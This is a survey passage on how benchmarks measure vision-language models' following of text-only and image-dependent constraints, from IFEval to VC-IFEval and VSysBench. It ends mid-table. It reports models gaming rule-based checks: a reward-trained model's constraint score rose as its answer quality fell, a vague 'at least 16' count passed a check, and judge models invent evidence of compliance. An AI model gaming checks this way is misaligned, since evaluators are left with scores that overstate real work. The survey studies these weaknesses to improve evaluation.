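# Measuring whether vision-language models follow constraints that depend on image content

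## Instructions, constraints and the text-only benchmarks

A vision-language model, which many papers call a multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and writes text as output. *VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives typical queries, such as asking how many apples are in an image or requesting a poem about a scene in the style of Robert Frost. Users often attach conditions to these requests, for example that the answer be three sentences long, be in French, or not mention the people in the background. Instruction-following benchmarks measure how well models meet such conditions. Each consists of a fixed set of prompts and a procedure for deciding which conditions a response satisfies.

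A checker needs only the response to verify a constraint on length or wording, but also needs the image when the constraint depends on what the image shows. A model that made little use of the image may still pass by guessing correctly. The benchmarks that try to address this problem developed from text-only methods and use most of the same vocabulary and scoring.

### The task and its constraints

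An instruction has two parts. The task is what to produce, such as a summary or a scene description, and a constraint is an added condition the response must satisfy. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) writes the pair as a task *t* and one or more output constraints *c*, and *MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides instructions about images in the same way.

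Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street and writes, "Describe the scene in at most 50 words, avoid commas, and mention only objects on the left." The task is to describe the scene, and the prompt adds three constraints. The word limit and the comma ban are text-only constraints, because a reader can check them from the response alone. The restriction to objects on the left is image-dependent, because checking it requires the photograph, and the same response could pass with one image and fail with another.

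A task and its constraint can conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur more than once. Writing a usable recipe under that rule is nearly impossible, so the response will favor either the recipe or the rule at the expense of the other.

### IFEval

Most later benchmarks build on IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* as a cheap and repeatable alternative to human raters. It has 541 text prompts, and a short program can check each constraint in them. The constraints belong to 25 types in nine groups.

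| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | use a given word a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | write the whole response in one named language |
| Length | 4 | at least, around or at most a number of words |
| Detectable content | 2 | add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | exactly a given number of bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | repeat the request, then answer it |
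| Letter case | 3 | lowercase letters only |
| Start and end | 2 | finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | no commas |

To make the prompts, Zhou and colleagues appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request. Some combinations were illogical, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they prompted a language model to find these and removed them. They then had a model rephrase each prompt, because a tested model might handle only one phrasing of a constraint well. Finally, they checked and edited the prompts by hand.

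A rule check is a program that takes the response and the constraint's parameters and returns true or false. It searches for a comma to check the comma constraint and counts words to check a length limit. The same response always gets the same verdict, but the verdict can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues mention an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type prevent an exact text match, so the program returns false even though a reader would accept the ending.

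IFEval checks each response in two ways. The strict check runs on the response as written. The loose check runs on eight versions of it and counts the constraint as satisfied if any version passes. The eight versions are the original response and the results of applying one, two or all three of these edits: removing the marks for bold and italic type, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line.

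IFEval also calculates accuracy at two levels. Instruction-level accuracy is the percentage of all constraints that the responses satisfy. Prompt-level accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which the response satisfies every constraint.

An invented prompt shows how these work together. The task is to explain why dough rises, and the constraints are to use the word "yeast" at least twice, stay within 40 words and avoid commas. The model first writes the line "Sure, here is a short explanation:" and then "In dough the yeast feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide. The gas collects in small bubbles and the dough swells around them. Warmth makes the yeast work faster."

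| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| "Yeast" at least twice | pass | pass |
| At most 40 words (the response has 36) | pass | pass |
| No commas | fail | pass |
| Contribution to instruction-level accuracy | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Contribution to prompt-level accuracy | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The only comma is in the polite opening line, which the loose check deletes. Whether this is fair depends on what the user wanted the text for. The deletion can also hide a real violation. If the limit were 30 words, the response would be six words too long, but the loose check would pass it because exactly 30 words remain without the opening. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge such false positives and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

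On the strict check, GPT-4 satisfied 83.57% of constraints in late 2023 but satisfied every constraint in only 76.89% of prompts. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.76% and 43.07% on the same two measures. Loose checking raised each figure by about two to four points.

These numbers don't measure whether the model did the task. The response "yeast yeast" satisfies all three constraints on the dough prompt but doesn't explain anything. This matters most when developers reuse the rule checks as a training signal. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of the open model Tülu 3 this way, rewarding it for every constraint it met. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

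### Constraints that need a judge model

A program can count words, but it has no rule for deciding whether a text is funny. Zhou and colleagues left out constraints such as "write with a funny tone" because the standard for meeting them is unclear, and careful readers may well disagree. Requests to write for a certain audience or keep up a persona are hard to check for the same reason. Researchers usually handle such constraints by prompting a language model, called a judge model, to decide whether a response satisfies them.

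Judge models have weaknesses too, and some of the worst are in checks that programs do easily. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge model with automatically written code on pairs of responses, where the checker had to pick the one that followed the instruction better. When the worse response broke a constraint on length, format or keywords, the code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and the judge model 31.5%. When it broke a constraint on style or content, the judge model picked correctly 48.1% of the time and the code 13.2%. Using code for the first group and the judge model for the second gave the best overall result, though still only 58.1%.

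Judge models also tend to err towards leniency. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten IFEval constraints at once. The success rate was 0.657 when scored by a judge model and 0.213 when scored by rule checks. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reports that judges often invent evidence to support a verdict of "compliant", and recommends using code for every objective check.

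Code can't check tone or audience, so scores on these constraints depend partly on the choice of judge. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score the same responses from 14 models. Switching judges moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average and by as much as 8.7, but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Agreement between judges on single items was only moderate after correction for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.64). The raw agreement was 94–96%, but about 90% of items pass under any judge, so high agreement is expected by chance. One judge's scores are therefore good evidence of which of two models is better, but they don't reliably measure how often either succeeds.

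### Text-only constraint following in 2026

IFEval is nearly saturated. Pyatkin and colleagues noted that by mid-2025 even some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. They suspected that models had overfitted to its 25 constraint types. To test this, they wrote 58 new types, attached them to real user requests and released the resulting 300 prompts as IFBench. Tülu 3 scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 28.9 on IFBench, where leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet also scored below 50%. Overfitting probably explains much of this gap, but not necessarily all of it, because Pyatkin and colleagues also chose constraints for their difficulty, such as requiring two declarative sentences for every question in the response.

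Scores on IFBench have since risen unevenly. *Why Artificial Analysis uses Ai2's IFBench instruction-following eval* (Ai2, May 2026) lists Grok 4.20 at 82.9% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of a broad index of model ability. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is 83.3%, for Grok 4.3.

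Much of the recent work varies the number of constraints. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) calls the decline in compliance with more instructions robust and repeatedly replicated. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured this decline on 15 models with one to twelve constraints per prompt, using only rule checks. The average pass rate per constraint declined gradually, roughly following 72% × 0.922^(*k*−1), where *k* is the number of constraints in the prompt. At eight constraints it was still about 41%, but only 5.7% of responses satisfied all eight. The share of responses satisfying every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

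Xu and colleagues found a similar fall in conversations where the user states constraints in different turns and the final response must satisfy them all. On average, the models succeeded on 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of the tasks with program-checked constraints. Conversation length, which ranged from four to ten user turns, made no detectable difference, so the models do not seem to fail because they forget constraints. Letting a model reason before answering helped, raising Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

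In Vasileva's data, each added constraint makes the others a little harder to satisfy, but Xu and colleagues saw no such effect. Their pass rate for individual constraints stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. This may be partly because they kept a task only if a strong model had satisfied all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. That filter probably removes more of the hard constraints from tasks with three constraints than from tasks with one.

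Scores also depend on how much text each constraint covers. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to draft documents in which most constraints each applied to a single section, for example that one section must be in German. The strongest models scored close to the maximum on these tasks, which had up to 80 constraints, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96. When the constraints applied to the whole document, no model scored above 0.85, even with far fewer constraints. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88 on the first format and 0.65 on the second, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.94 and 0.66. These scores give partial credit for each constraint met, which makes them look much higher than Vasileva's all-or-nothing figures.

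There is no single number of constraints that a model can handle. Kutomanov had the older model GPT-4o mini replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of simple rules, and estimated that it could follow about 37 rules at once while getting 95% of the replacements right. Yet GPT-5.5 cannot reliably meet seven constraints on the form of an essay. Text-only constraint following remains unsolved in 2026 when several demanding constraints apply to the same text, so a vision-language model that fails a prompt with five constraints may still have perceived the image correctly.

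### The first benchmarks with images

Zhou and colleagues named multimodal use as a next step for IFEval, and their example was a request to generate images. In most later work, the image is instead part of the input.

VisIT-Bench came out in the same year as IFEval but tests how well vision-language models handle the open-ended requests that people make of a chatbot. Bitton and colleagues drew up 70 "instruction families", such as home renovation and gardening tips, and collected 592 queries across them. For each query, a crowdworker wrote a caption with the details a reader would need to carry out the instruction without seeing the image. For a question about whether a wheelchair user could enter a shop, the caption described ramps and obstacles. GPT-4 then wrote a reference answer to each query from the caption, and human annotators removed the incorrect answers.

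The captions also made automatic judging possible. GPT-4 read the instruction, the caption and two competing responses, and chose the better response without seeing the image. How well this works depends on the caption. In a trial on 150 queries, GPT-4 followed the instruction correctly 91% of the time with the purpose-written captions and 31% of the time with general captions from an image-captioning model. Human raters preferred the best vision-language model of the time to the reference answer in only 27.4% of comparisons. Because VisIT-Bench compares whole responses, its results can't be used to identify which constraint a response broke.

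*MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) moved closer to IFEval. It pairs 400 images with handwritten prompts, each built from several "sub-instructions" drawn from eight categories. Some sub-instructions concern the picture, such as describing part of it or reading text in it, while others concern length, genre or grammar. GPT-4o scores each component, with weights that add up to ten points.

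In one prompt the model must imagine being the dog in the photograph and list two objects it can see without moving its head, in bullet points and within 20 words. The dog's point of view is worth four points and the other three components are worth two points each. GPT-4o, here the model under test, named a guitar and a car. It lost two points because the car was behind the man, out of the dog's sight, and so scored eight. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 got the point of view right but named three objects, and XComposer2 left out the bullet points. Both also scored eight. The mistake about the image and the mistake about layout therefore lost the same number of points, and the total score does not distinguish them.

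GPT-4o had the best overall score on MIA-Bench in 2024, at 88.58%. The best open model reached 79.84%, according to *MME-Survey* (2024). Less than a year later, Ding and colleagues complained that existing multimodal benchmarks had saturated, with nearly all models above 80%, and that the benchmarks' constraints were "weakly correlated with visual content". Many open models scored well below 80% in the original results, so the first complaint must reflect newer models. The second conflicts with a principle Qian and colleagues stated for MIA-Bench, that nobody should be able to answer its prompts correctly without the image.

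Both sides are partly right, because a prompt can require the image even when most of its constraints do not. In the dog example, only the four points for the dog's view depend on the photograph, and a model could earn the other six without seeing it. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) accordingly describes MIA-Bench as a test of layered textual constraints on responses to images. Ding and colleagues built MM-IFEval to improve on MIA-Bench. Within a year, *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026), which introduced VC-IFEval, raised much the same objection to MM-IFEval and gave an example in which a model that had received no image fully satisfied the textual constraint.

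## What makes a constraint depend on the image

Complaints that a benchmark's constraints have too little to do with its images conflate two questions: whether the model needs the image to write a response, and whether the person or program checking the response needs it.

### One input or two

A constraint depends on the image if at least one response passes with one image and fails with another. The check for a text-only constraint is a function *v*(*r*) that takes the response *r* and returns pass or fail. The check for an image-dependent constraint, *v*(*r*, *I*), also takes the image *I*. Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2026) write every check in *VISA*, a system that generates training data for instruction following, as a function of the image, the instruction and the response. In their notation, a constraint is text-only if the function does not depend on the image.

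If someone mirrors the street photograph from the previous section, a response that followed the rule to mention only objects on the left now breaks it, but the response's word count and commas stay the same.

Some benchmarks build this kind of swap into their questions. *ESC* (2026) describes MMVP as a set of 300 multiple-choice questions in 150 pairs. The questions in a pair have the same wording and options, such as "open" or "closed", but different images and different correct answers. A model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer to the same text gets at most one question in each pair right, or 50% overall. If only pairs with both answers right counted, that model would score zero, and a model that chose randomly between the two options would average 25%.

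A checker can use a record of what the image contains instead of processing the image itself. Some items in *MM-IFEval-Pro* ask the model to transcribe the text in an image. The developers produced these images from known text, so a program can compare the response with the stored original. The response passes if the normalized edit distance, roughly the share of characters that would have to change, is below 0.1. The constraint still depends on the image, because a correct transcription of one image would fail for another.

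Whether a constraint depends on the image also varies with the images considered. Zeng and colleagues note that a constraint on spatial relations is empty for a close-up portrait, where there may be no second object to relate to the face. Their system therefore selects constraint types based on each image. A label such as "spatial" describes what a constraint is usually about, but doesn't guarantee that the image matters in a particular item.

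### How far a response can get without the image

The strict definition groups together constraints that depend on the image to very different degrees. Ding and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a constraint against mentioning a chef's gender, which can usually be checked without the image. The response "The chef adds herbs to a steaming pan" passes and a response that calls the chef "she" fails, whoever the chef is. But if a response says "a woman is stirring the pan" and never uses the word "chef", a reader needs the photograph to know whether the woman is the chef. That possibility is enough to make the constraint image-dependent under the strict definition, although a model can easily satisfy it without using the image.

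A graded measure separates such cases from constraints that are hard to meet blind. None of the benchmarks defines one, so the measure used here, the blind pass rate, is an addition to their vocabulary. Take a prompt and the pool of images that could plausibly accompany it. The blind pass rate *b* is the largest share of those images with which any single response would pass:

*b* = max over *r* of the share of images *I* for which *v*(*r*, *I*) = pass

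A responder who knows the pool but can't see the image does best by submitting the response that passes most often. Choosing at random among several responses doesn't help, because the average of their pass rates can't exceed the highest of them. Real models don't know the pool and may not find the best response, so their average score in a no-image run will tend to fall below that response's pass rate.

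| Constraint | Can changing only the image change the verdict? | Blind pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use no more than 60 words | No | 100% |
| Do not mention the chef's gender | Only if it is unclear who the chef is | 100% |
| Describe only the upper-right quadrant | Yes | Low if the description must be specific |
| Count the blue chairs | Yes | The share of images with the most common count |
| Predict what happens next | Yes | High if a generic prediction is acceptable |

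A text-only constraint that some response can satisfy has a blind pass rate of 100%, because that response passes with every image.

The quadrant constraint requires a response to describe something in the quadrant and prohibits it from naming objects elsewhere. A response that names no objects satisfies the prohibition for every image, so the prohibition alone has a blind pass rate of 100%. The requirement to describe something that is really in the quadrant makes the image necessary, although "a patch of sky" would still be a good guess for outdoor photographs. To rule out such guesses, a checker would have to require details that vary from picture to picture.

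For the chairs, the rate depends on how the counts are distributed. If 35 of 100 photographs show two blue chairs, 25 show three, 20 show four and 20 show more, the response "There are two blue chairs" passes with 35 of them, so *b* is 35%. Choosing images with a wider spread of counts could lower *b*, but hedging raises it again, because "at least two blue chairs" is true of all 100 photographs. Such hedging is a realistic worry, as *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* prints an example from the training set that accompanies VC-IFEval in which the prompt asks for the total number of chairs in a conference room and the model response is that there are "at least 16".

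Predictions are harder to check because a still photograph rarely shows what happened next, so the checker has to judge plausibility. "The batter will swing at the ball" is plausible for a photograph of a baseball game but not for one of a kitchen. "The people will carry on with what they are doing" suits almost any photograph with people in it. The blind pass rate of this constraint could therefore be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on whether the checker requires a prediction specific to the scene.

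### MM-IFEval's two kinds of question

Ding and colleagues divide MM-IFEval's 400 questions into two levels. The 300 compose-level questions are open-ended tasks with constraints drawn from 32 types in six groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rhetoric and logic | 2 | include a metaphor |
| Language and format | 14 | answer in Spanish |
| Text length | 3 | write exactly four paragraphs |
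| Mathematics | 2 | keep two decimal places for all numbers |
| Action | 7 | answer in the style of a sports commentator |
| Keywords | 4 | mention "GreenTech" exactly three times |

The list includes tone, audience and role, which IFEval left out, but its constraints are no more visual than IFEval's. None of the 32 definitions refers to an image, and neither do the examples Ding and colleagues give. The closest is a type in the action group that applies only under a stated condition. That condition could in principle be something visible, but their example is a request for legal advice. In the abstract of the published version, Ding and colleagues describe this part of the benchmark as "textual constraints for output responses".

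As in MIA-Bench, the task may need the image even though the constraints do not. In one compose-level question, the model receives a chart and must name the region with the highest apple production and analyze why. The five constraints are to keep the output in the same unit, add a concise title, write from the perspective of a Mexican agricultural expert, use three to five sentences per paragraph, and number the reasons. A model could name the wrong region and still meet all five. Ding and colleagues check constraints with programs, a judge model that reads the constraint and the response, or a judge model that compares two responses. None of these methods checks the named region against the chart.

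The other 100 questions are perception-level. Each has a single correct answer that the model must get from the image. The images fall into 13 classes, including web pages, diagrams, posters and pairs of pictures with differences to find. One question is about a half-covered poster, and its answer would be wrong for a different poster, so it is image-dependent in the strict sense. The blind pass rate depends on the number of plausible answers. It is at least 50% for a yes-or-no question, but could be near zero for a question about a particular phrase on a crowded web page.

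Perception-level questions have a different weakness as a test of instruction following. Zeng and colleagues compare them to visual question answering, an older kind of benchmark in which a model answers a question about a picture, and point out that instruction following is probably not the only bottleneck. A model that misreads small print gets the question wrong even if it understood and obeyed every instruction. MM-IFEval covers constraints unrelated to the image and questions that depend on it entirely, but much less in between, such as an open-ended description restricted to one part of a scene. Compose-level questions make up three quarters of the benchmark, so they dominate the overall score.

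### The photographer's journal

*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* argues that models can pass MM-IFEval on textual skill alone, and supports this with one worked example. The task, which appears in Ding and colleagues' task pool, is to imagine being the photographer who took the picture and to explain briefly why this moment was worth capturing and what story it should convey. The constraints are:

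- present two main points, one on the choice of moment and one on the story;
- put a short bulleted sub-list under each point;
- provide a concise title;
- write exactly three paragraphs, for the introduction, the main explanation and the conclusion;
- end with a paragraph that summarizes the key arguments and repeats the emotional impact;
- write in the form of a personal journal entry.

Given these instructions without the image, a model wrote a journal entry called "The Quiet Beauty of Stillness", in which the photographer walks through busy city streets and notices a moment of calm. In the middle paragraph, the photographer praises the contrast with the surrounding noise, the feeling that emptiness conveys and the simplicity of the composition. In the last, the photographer explains that the photograph is about emotion and memory rather than what is visible. Apart from the city setting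 and some open space, the entry mentions almost nothing that a reader could look for in the picture.

*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* is too generous in saying that this response "fully satisfies the textual constraint". The printed response has a title line followed by three paragraphs, labeled as introduction, main explanation and conclusion. A human reader would probably accept this as exactly three paragraphs, because the prompt also asks for a title and gives each paragraph's purpose. However, MM-IFEval checks paragraph counts with a program that takes a lower and an upper limit, both three here. If the program counts the title as a paragraph, it finds four and returns a fail.

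The sub-lists are a clearer problem because the printed response has none. Its middle paragraph gives three reasons in continuous prose, and the story the photographer hopes to convey never appears as a separate second point. The original response may have had bullets that the figure's layout removed, but as printed, the entry breaks at least one of the constraints it supposedly satisfies.

These failures don't answer the criticism of MM-IFEval, because none of them was caused by the missing image. The model could have added two sub-lists about solitude and silence without knowing anything about the photograph. Text-only constraints can by definition be satisfied without the image, so a single example does little more than show what such a response looks like. It can't establish how often models pass without the image in practice, since the critics picked it to illustrate their point. It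 also doesn't apply to the 100 perception-level questions, where a journal entry about stillness would get no credit.

The criticism also assumes that MM-IFEval's score should measure visual understanding. The compose-level questions can measure whether a model keeps to a word limit when the prompt includes an image, but a high score on them is not evidence that the model looked at the image.

### Which of VC-IFEval's constraints need the image

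VC-IFEval has 300 items whose constraints are meant to make a task impossible to complete through textual reasoning alone. The constraints belong to ten types, five "objective and analytical" and five "inferential and creative". The examples below come from the benchmark's constraint pool, and the last column applies the idea of the blind pass rate to them.

| Type | Example | Does a response need the image? |
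|---|---|---|
| *Objective* | | |
| Spatial | describe only the objects in the upper-right quadrant | Yes |
| Attribute | explain how the brick wall's texture and material contribute to the scene | Only a little, since the prompt reveals the wall |
| Comparative | compare the two vehicles in size, color and purpose | Yes |
| Counting | count the visible blue chairs | Yes, apart from lucky guesses |
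| Text in the image | transcribe and explain the text on the billboard | Yes |
| *Inferential* | | |
| Causal and temporal | predict what is most likely to happen next | Only for a specific prediction |
| Mood and atmosphere | analyze how light and color create a calm or tense mood | To choose the mood and cite real details |
| Perspective and role-play | describe the scene as a child on the swing | For what the child could see |
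| Hypothetical | explain how the atmosphere would change at night | Hardly |
| Abstract | connect visual details to a theme such as isolation | To cite real details |

The objective types mostly need the image, but the brick wall constraint is a partial exception. A model can write, without seeing the image, that the wall's rough surface gives the scene a rustic, weathered character. Naming a visible object makes the constraint sound precise, but it also reveals part of the answer.

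The conference-room prompt in the training set reveals far more: the long rectangular table, the black office chairs lined up symmetrically on both sides, the soft dark carpet, the ceiling lights and the large windows. A model could turn this list into a convincing description of the room without the photograph, although the prompt doesn't give the number of chairs or the content of the screen. Human editors refined the 300 benchmark items, so those may reveal less than this training prompt, but the same pipeline produced the first drafts of both.

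For the inferential types, whether checking a constraint requires the image depends largely on whether the checker looks at form or content. In the example of the child on the swing, a reader can tell from the text alone whether the response speaks in a child's voice from a position on a swing, but needs the image to check whether it describes things that are in the picture and that the child could see. MIA-Bench's question about the dog's view checked content, which is more demanding.

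MM-IFEval classifies role imitation and narrative perspective as textual constraints, while VC-IFEval classifies perspective and role-play as visual. The photographer's journal is also role-play about an image. If a checker judged responses to VC-IFEval's role-play constraints on form alone, a model could pass without seeing the image, which is the problem the journal example was meant to expose.

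Hypothetical constraints depend least on the image, because general knowledge often supplies the answer. One constraint for a photograph of a ski resort is to describe how the movement of people would change if the lift stopped. In the preferred response from the training data, skiers would pile up at the bottom while they waited. Anyone who knows what a ski lift does could write that, and the original prompt already includes the suggestion "a backlog near the lift". Similarly, the conference-room prompt calls for a description of how the atmosphere would change with the blinds closed, but adds that the room would become more intimate and focused. The model response repeats this as "a more intimate or focused setting".

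Mood is somewhat more dependent on the image. Without seeing the image, a model can guess between "calm" and "tense", often with help from the subject of the prompt, but it can't reliably cite the actual light and colors in support. However, people apply different standards to such constraints. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* shows two human annotators' verdicts on one response about the ski resort. They agreed on four of the five constraints and disagreed on the one about mood and atmosphere. A single disagreement is weak evidence, but a loose standard makes it easier for a vague response to pass.

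VC-IFEval's instructions to its judge model, GPT-4o, support the stricter reading. They require the judge to base each verdict on visual evidence and to give a point only when a constraint is fully met. If GPT-4o applies this consistently, a response about mood or role-play has to fit the picture as well as the required form. A prediction about a stopped ski lift would probably pass either way, because it is true of the picture even though it isn't derived from it.

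### VSysBench and the limits of a visual category

*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) introduced VSysBench, which puts its constraints in the system message, the text a developer uses to set a model's behavior before the user writes anything. The user then asks a question about an image. The 2,258 samples cover five categories of constraint, one of them explicitly visual, divided into 22 sub-categories.

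| Category | Sub-categories | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 474 | explain the image to a five-year-old |
| Format | 6 | 496 | write no more than three sentences |
| Background knowledge | 3 | 392 | describe the main subject without its real name |
| Content control | 5 | 454 | calculate a total price from the number of apples |
| Visual processing | 3 | 442 | give the location of every object mentioned |

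Visual processing makes up about 20% of the samples, but other parts of the taxonomy also contain constraints that depend on the image. For example, a model has to count the apples in an image to calculate their total price at $0.75 each. The content-control category also includes constraints that apply only under some visible condition, and one format sub-category requires hashtags based on what the image shows, such as a brand name. These four sub-categories contain 351 samples and bring the image-dependent share to about 35%. Including another 135 samples, which require source labels that separate visible evidence from outside knowledge, would raise the share to 41%.

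The ban on real names is a constraint that a model can follow without seeing the image, but a checker can't verify without knowing what the image shows. If the image shows the Eiffel Tower, a response containing the words "Eiffel Tower" violates the ban, but the same words would be harmless in a response about a different building. A model can obey the ban without seeing the image by naming nothing, so the constraint has a blind pass rate of 100% even though it is image-dependent.

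Some constraints in the visual category have a textual part that a model can satisfy without using the image. In one sample, the user asks which fruit is to the right of the plums, and the system message requires a location tag after each mention of the main subject. The reference answer tags the plums as "center" and the orange as "center-right". Yeo and Kim show a response that follows the tag format but calls the fruit a banana, and they count the constraint as satisfied and the answer as wrong. The constraint is text-only, despite its category, if any location tag satisfies it, but image-dependent if the location must be correct. Even then, a model could reasonably guess "right" from the question.

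## How images are turned into test items

Writing hundreds of image-specific instructions by hand is slow, so recent benchmarks use models to draft them, then filter or correct the drafts. The MM-IFEngine pipeline produced MM-IFEval, and a similar pipeline, VC-IFEngine, produced VC-IFEval. Both pipelines also produce training data. It is hard to tie each instruction closely to its image without revealing what the image shows.

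Suppose a photograph shows a busy city street with a crowd, several vehicles and a police officer near a barrier. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* lists six constraints for a scene like this as sample output from VC-IFEngine. These constraints and an invented task together show how an image becomes a test item.

### Filtering the images

VC-IFEngine starts with images from three existing datasets. To remove those with too little in them, it scores each image with IC9600, a measure of visual complexity, and keeps those above 0.50. The street would probably pass, but a mug on a white table would not. The developers chose 0.50 because the mean and median of a sample from their image pool were both about 0.50, so the filter keeps roughly half of the images. An image that passes is more complex than most in the pool, but it may still not support six constraints.

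The models that write the tasks and constraints may misread very cluttered images. VC-IFEngine therefore also runs the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), which lists the objects it recognizes in an image. For the street, the list might be "person, car, police officer, barrier, street light". VC-IFEngine gives priority to images with clear, distinct objects, which probably makes the items more reliable but also removes some of the images that vision-language models find hardest to perceive.

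Ding and colleagues use the same two tools to select natural scenes for MM-IFEngine, and also discard low-resolution images. They take charts, geometry figures and app screens from separate datasets, which adds kinds of images that a search for rich natural scenes would miss.

Neither tool measures how easily a model could guess what an image shows without seeing it. A photo of a crowded supermarket is complex and full of recognizable objects, but a model can guess that it contains shelves, carts and queues. A close-up of a thermometer might fail the complexity filter even though a model couldn't reliably guess the temperature. Rich images give a pipeline more to write about, but they don't necessarily lower the blind pass rate.

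### Choosing the task

The next step turns an image, and its original question if the dataset has one, into a single task. Suppose the street photograph came with the question "Is the barrier on the left or the right?" VC-IFEngine has a model check whether the question is open-ended enough to extend with visual constraints. This one has a short, fixed answer, so the model rejects it and picks a replacement from 18 templates, such as a request to describe all visible objects and their relative positions. It then rewrites the template to fit the image, perhaps as "Describe the busy street, including the crowd, the vehicles and the police barrier."

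That sentence already reveals a good deal. The rewriting prompt requires some of this, since the model must mention the scene, setting or main objects to make the task clear.

Rejecting closed questions also makes answers harder to check, because an open-ended description has no single correct answer to compare with. Counting chairs and imagining the scene at night appear both in the templates and in the constraints that come later, so a test item could include the same request twice unless a later check catches it.

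MM-IFEngine works similarly. If an image has no question, GPT-4o receives a few examples from a pool of 16 tasks and chooses or writes suitable tasks. If the image has a question, the pipeline tries to reuse it. Ding and colleagues found that reused questions often clashed with the constraints, because the questions needed short answers while most of the constraints suited longer texts. "What are the chefs doing?" needs only a few words, so requiring four paragraphs would make little sense. For reused questions, the pipeline therefore selects compatible constraint types first and writes the constraints in a separate step.

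### Selecting and writing the constraints

VC-IFEngine gives a model the image, the task and the pool of ten constraint types, and has it select the six most relevant. The model then turns each type into a constraint for this particular image. The sample output for the street is roughly as follows:

1. focus on how people and vehicles are arranged in the left half;
2. compare how dense the crowd is in the foreground and background;
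3. take the viewpoint of a police officer standing by the barrier;
4. note how the street lights contrast in color with the sky;
5. give the number of vehicles on the main street;
6. explain how the light and atmosphere make the city feel vibrant.

Four of these are objective and two, the officer's viewpoint and the atmosphere, are inferential. Each group has only five types, so an item with six constraints must include at least one inferential constraint unless the pipeline uses a type twice. This matters because several inferential types depend only weakly on the image.

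The two pipelines also differ in what the constraint writer receives. In simplified notation, with *T* for the task, *S* for the sampled constraint types and *I* for the image, they produce a list of constraints *C* as follows:

- MM-IFEngine: *C* = *L*(*S*, *T*)
- VC-IFEngine: *C* = *L*(*I*, *S*, *T*)

In MM-IFEngine's formula, the model *L* writes the constraints from the text of the task, which helps explain why so many of MM-IFEval's constraints concern form. A model given only the topic of chefs can still write a constraint against mentioning the chef's gender, but not one about the object next to the stove.

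A writer who sees the image can write constraints that depend on it, but can also more easily give away what it shows. VC-IFEngine's prompt requires each constraint to refer clearly to regions, objects or relations in the image. The sixth constraint for the street photograph also reveals that the mood is vibrant, which a model could have worked out from the image.

### Conflict checks and human correction

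A model then reviews the six constraints together, looking for conflicts, excessive overlap and constraints that stray from the task. It either passes the set or suggests small changes.

The street constraints show why this is difficult. If "focus on" means leaving out the right half, it conflicts with counting vehicles along the whole main street. The officer's viewpoint is also awkward, because someone at the barrier would see a different foreground and background from the camera. If a response dealt with each constraint in its own paragraph, a lenient reader would accept it, but a strict reader could fail it for discussing the right half at all. A clearer version would ask for a paragraph on the left half, then a count of vehicles on the whole street.

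People then refine the VC-IFEval drafts to remove ambiguities, and GPT-4o does a final check for conflicts. MM-IFEval also uses human annotation followed by another model check.

| | MM-IFEval | VC-IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 400 (300 compose-level, 100 perception-level) | 300 |
| Task pool | 16 | 18 |
| Constraint types | 32 | 10 |
| Constraints per item | 5.1 on average | 6 in the first draft |
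| Input to the constraint writer | task and sampled types | image, task and sampled types |
| Final steps | human annotation, then a model check | human correction, then a GPT-4o check |

MM-IFEval's compose-level questions average 5.1 constraints each, or about 1,530 in total. VC-IFEval would have 1,800 if every item kept all six constraints, but the conflict checks may have removed some.

Two annotators also examined 200 samples from the training set that accompanies VC-IFEval, which gives a rough idea of what the pipeline produces. They counted a sample as valid if the response satisfied at least 83% of its constraints, or five out of six. Even with one failure allowed, only 84% of samples were valid. This figure depends on the quality of the responses as well as the instructions, so it doesn't show how many instructions were faulty. It also doesn't apply directly to the 300 benchmark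 items, which people had corrected.

### Starting from questions with known answers

Yeo and Kim built VSysBench by adding constraints to 517 image questions with known correct answers, taken from the MM-Vet v2 benchmark. They created one candidate per question for each of the 22 constraint sub-categories, giving 517 × 22 = 11,374 candidates.

| Stage | Samples left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
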